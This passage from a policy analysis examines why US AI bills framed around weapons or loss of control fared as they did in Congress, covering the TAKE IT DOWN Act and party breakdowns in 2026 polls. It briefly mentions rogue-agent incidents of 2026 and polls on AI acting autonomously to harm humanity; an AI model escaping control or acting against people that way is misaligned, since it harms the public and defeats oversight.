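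Leach thinks a pause has had little support partly because senators had absorbed the industry's claim that AI is unstoppable. In July 2023 Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush. The belief that AI is unstoppable may have kept him from considering a pause, but he still wanted regulation and was calling for licenses at the time.

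In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that securitization theory, which describes how issues become security matters, explains why AI reached the agenda but not how governments turn the threat into rules. They think that depends on each country's existing institutions. To test this, they measured which terms appear near each other in official AI documents from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025.

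In the American documents, "risk" had the most connections to other terms. The terms with the most influential connections were education, employment, finance, justice and health, while "safety" appeared most distinctively with "robustness" and "reliability". None of these terms refers to weapons. Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat AI as a system to improve while managing its risks sector by sector.

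That conclusion fits the studies, standards and reports that Congress has preferred. But it comes from a selection of policy documents, including Biden's order, and not from a study of Congress. The method may also exaggerate the importance of sectors. It counts terms that occur within 15 words of each other, so a sentence that lists education, employment and finance connects all three, even if the document contains little else about them.

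### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress acted on AI without a weapons threat when it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fake images made with AI. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalize those that do not comply.

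Several of the explanations above imply that the act should have failed. It imposes costs on many companies, and it regulates speech, which led civil liberties groups to warn that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe. It has nothing to do with weapons or China. The Romney bill had a far more frightening subject and did not reach a markup.

The act is a weaker precedent for overseeing frontier AI than its vote totals suggest. It applies to people who post images and to the platforms that host them. A company that trains an image model but runs no such platform does not have to test the model or build in safeguards. Several large technology companies supported the act, and its removal rule resembled how platforms already handled copyright complaints.

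The harm was also easier to establish. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, campaigned for the bill after a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Members of Congress did not have to estimate how likely such an event was or how much AI had contributed. Supporters of the Romney bill, by contrast, were asking them to act against an attack that had not happened.

If this difference matters, evidence that a harm has already happened may win more votes than the size of a possible catastrophe. But a documented harm is probably not enough by itself, since the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 have not yet led to a law.

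### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of framing

Comparing two bills that differed only in the reason given for them would show what the weapons argument accomplished. The closest pair in the table is the Romney bill, which is limited to weapons and cyber risks, and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, which is mostly about loss of control. Both have sponsors from both parties, use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and would fine developers at least a million dollars a day. Neither got out of the Senate Commerce Committee.

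The outcomes of the two bills don't show that the argument made no difference, because the first bill had far less time than the second. The Romney bill would also have let officials prohibit a release, which the other would not. Those stronger powers could have hurt the bill enough to hide any help it got from its weapons subject.

A list of well-known AI bills will also make cooperation between the parties look more common than it is, because people notice bills partly for having sponsors from both parties. A fair test would start with every AI bill introduced since 2023, including dozens that one member introduced alone, and compare those that mention weapons with those that do not.

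Even then, the partnership may have led to the argument. A Democrat who already has a Republican partner may write about weapons because both can agree on the subject. A handful of members also appear repeatedly. Klobuchar is a leading sponsor of three measures in the table and was negotiating another in 2026, so each new bill with her name on it adds less information than a bill from a new group would.

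Finally, only two of the fifteen measures became law, and one of them was a small part of a defense act. Two successes are too few for researchers to tell half a dozen explanations apart.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving congressional staff the same bill with different, randomly assigned justifications and asking whether their employers would sponsor it. This would be easier to do in a survey of voters, but voters' answers may not predict what senators do.

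### What polls show by party

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors more caution about AI, asked likely voters about oversight with and without mention of weapons. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The online sample had 1,007 people, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Each party made up about a third of the sample, so the margin for each is closer to seven points. The table compares answers to four of the poll's questions with the Maryland and Gallup results.

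| What respondents supported | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks | 56% | 65% | AI Policy Institute |
| A formal safety review before release, with no weapons named | 64% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| A bill requiring safety tests, including whether "bad actors" could weaponize a system | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
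| Congress addressing the "serious risk of losing control" of AI | 87% | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Tests for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% | 84% | Program for Public Consultation |
| Keeping rules on AI safety and data security | 88% | 79% | Gallup |

The first two questions are the most similar. Each described a plan involving the federal government, gave an argument on each side and asked whether people supported or opposed the plan. Republicans supported the version that named weapons about as much as the general one, while Democrats supported it somewhat less. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), national security testing had 59 percent support overall, the lowest of eight ways the survey asked about federal oversight.

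These differences are too small to show that mentioning weapons reduces support, and the wording varied in other ways. But nothing in the results suggests that voters in either party need to hear about weapons before they will support testing. The high figures for loss of control may also be too high, because that question asked people whether they agreed with a statement and gave no opposing argument, which tends to produce agreement.

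The Maryland respondents had read a briefing and arguments on both sides, so their answers show what people may think after some reflection. Their support is striking because the proposal covered loans, jobs and health insurance, not weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarizes the survey, reports that 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats also supported a treaty against weapons that fire without human control. The parties were about equally close on both subjects.

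The wording of some polls makes the weapons argument look more powerful. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI rules. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 81 percent thought the government should have the authority to delay a release that posed "a serious cybersecurity or biological threat". But respondents had to suppose that national security experts had already identified the threat, and deciding whether a model poses one is the hard part in practice. ARI also surveyed only Republicans, so the poll can't be used to compare the parties.

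In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over becoming the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so the poll did not show whether people would have been as cautious for other reasons.

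The Institute for Family Studies, a research group focused on marriage and family, compared weapons-related concerns with concerns about children and families in a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on May 7, 2026. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88 percent of voters wanted the government to evaluate AI for national security, and 87 percent wanted it to evaluate the effects on children and families. Trump and Harris voters supported these tests about equally. When the question described vetting as a White House proposal, 90 percent of Trump voters supported it, compared with 79 percent of Harris voters. The gap between the parties may therefore depend more on which party proposes the tests than on the type of risk.

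One result is more favorable to the weapons argument. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked adults which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose agents, even though rogue agents had been in the news for weeks. Harm by people includes much besides weapons, such as fraud and surveillance, but a senator who talks about terrorists is describing the kind of danger that worries more adults.

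General concern about AI is also bipartisan. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats saw at least some risk to society. The parties differed more on the pace of development, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey saying AI was developing too quickly.

Labow also reports that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Neither party has a reputation to protect on AI, so members of both can work together without giving up an advantage. For the same reason, party leaders may see little to gain from spending floor time on the issue.
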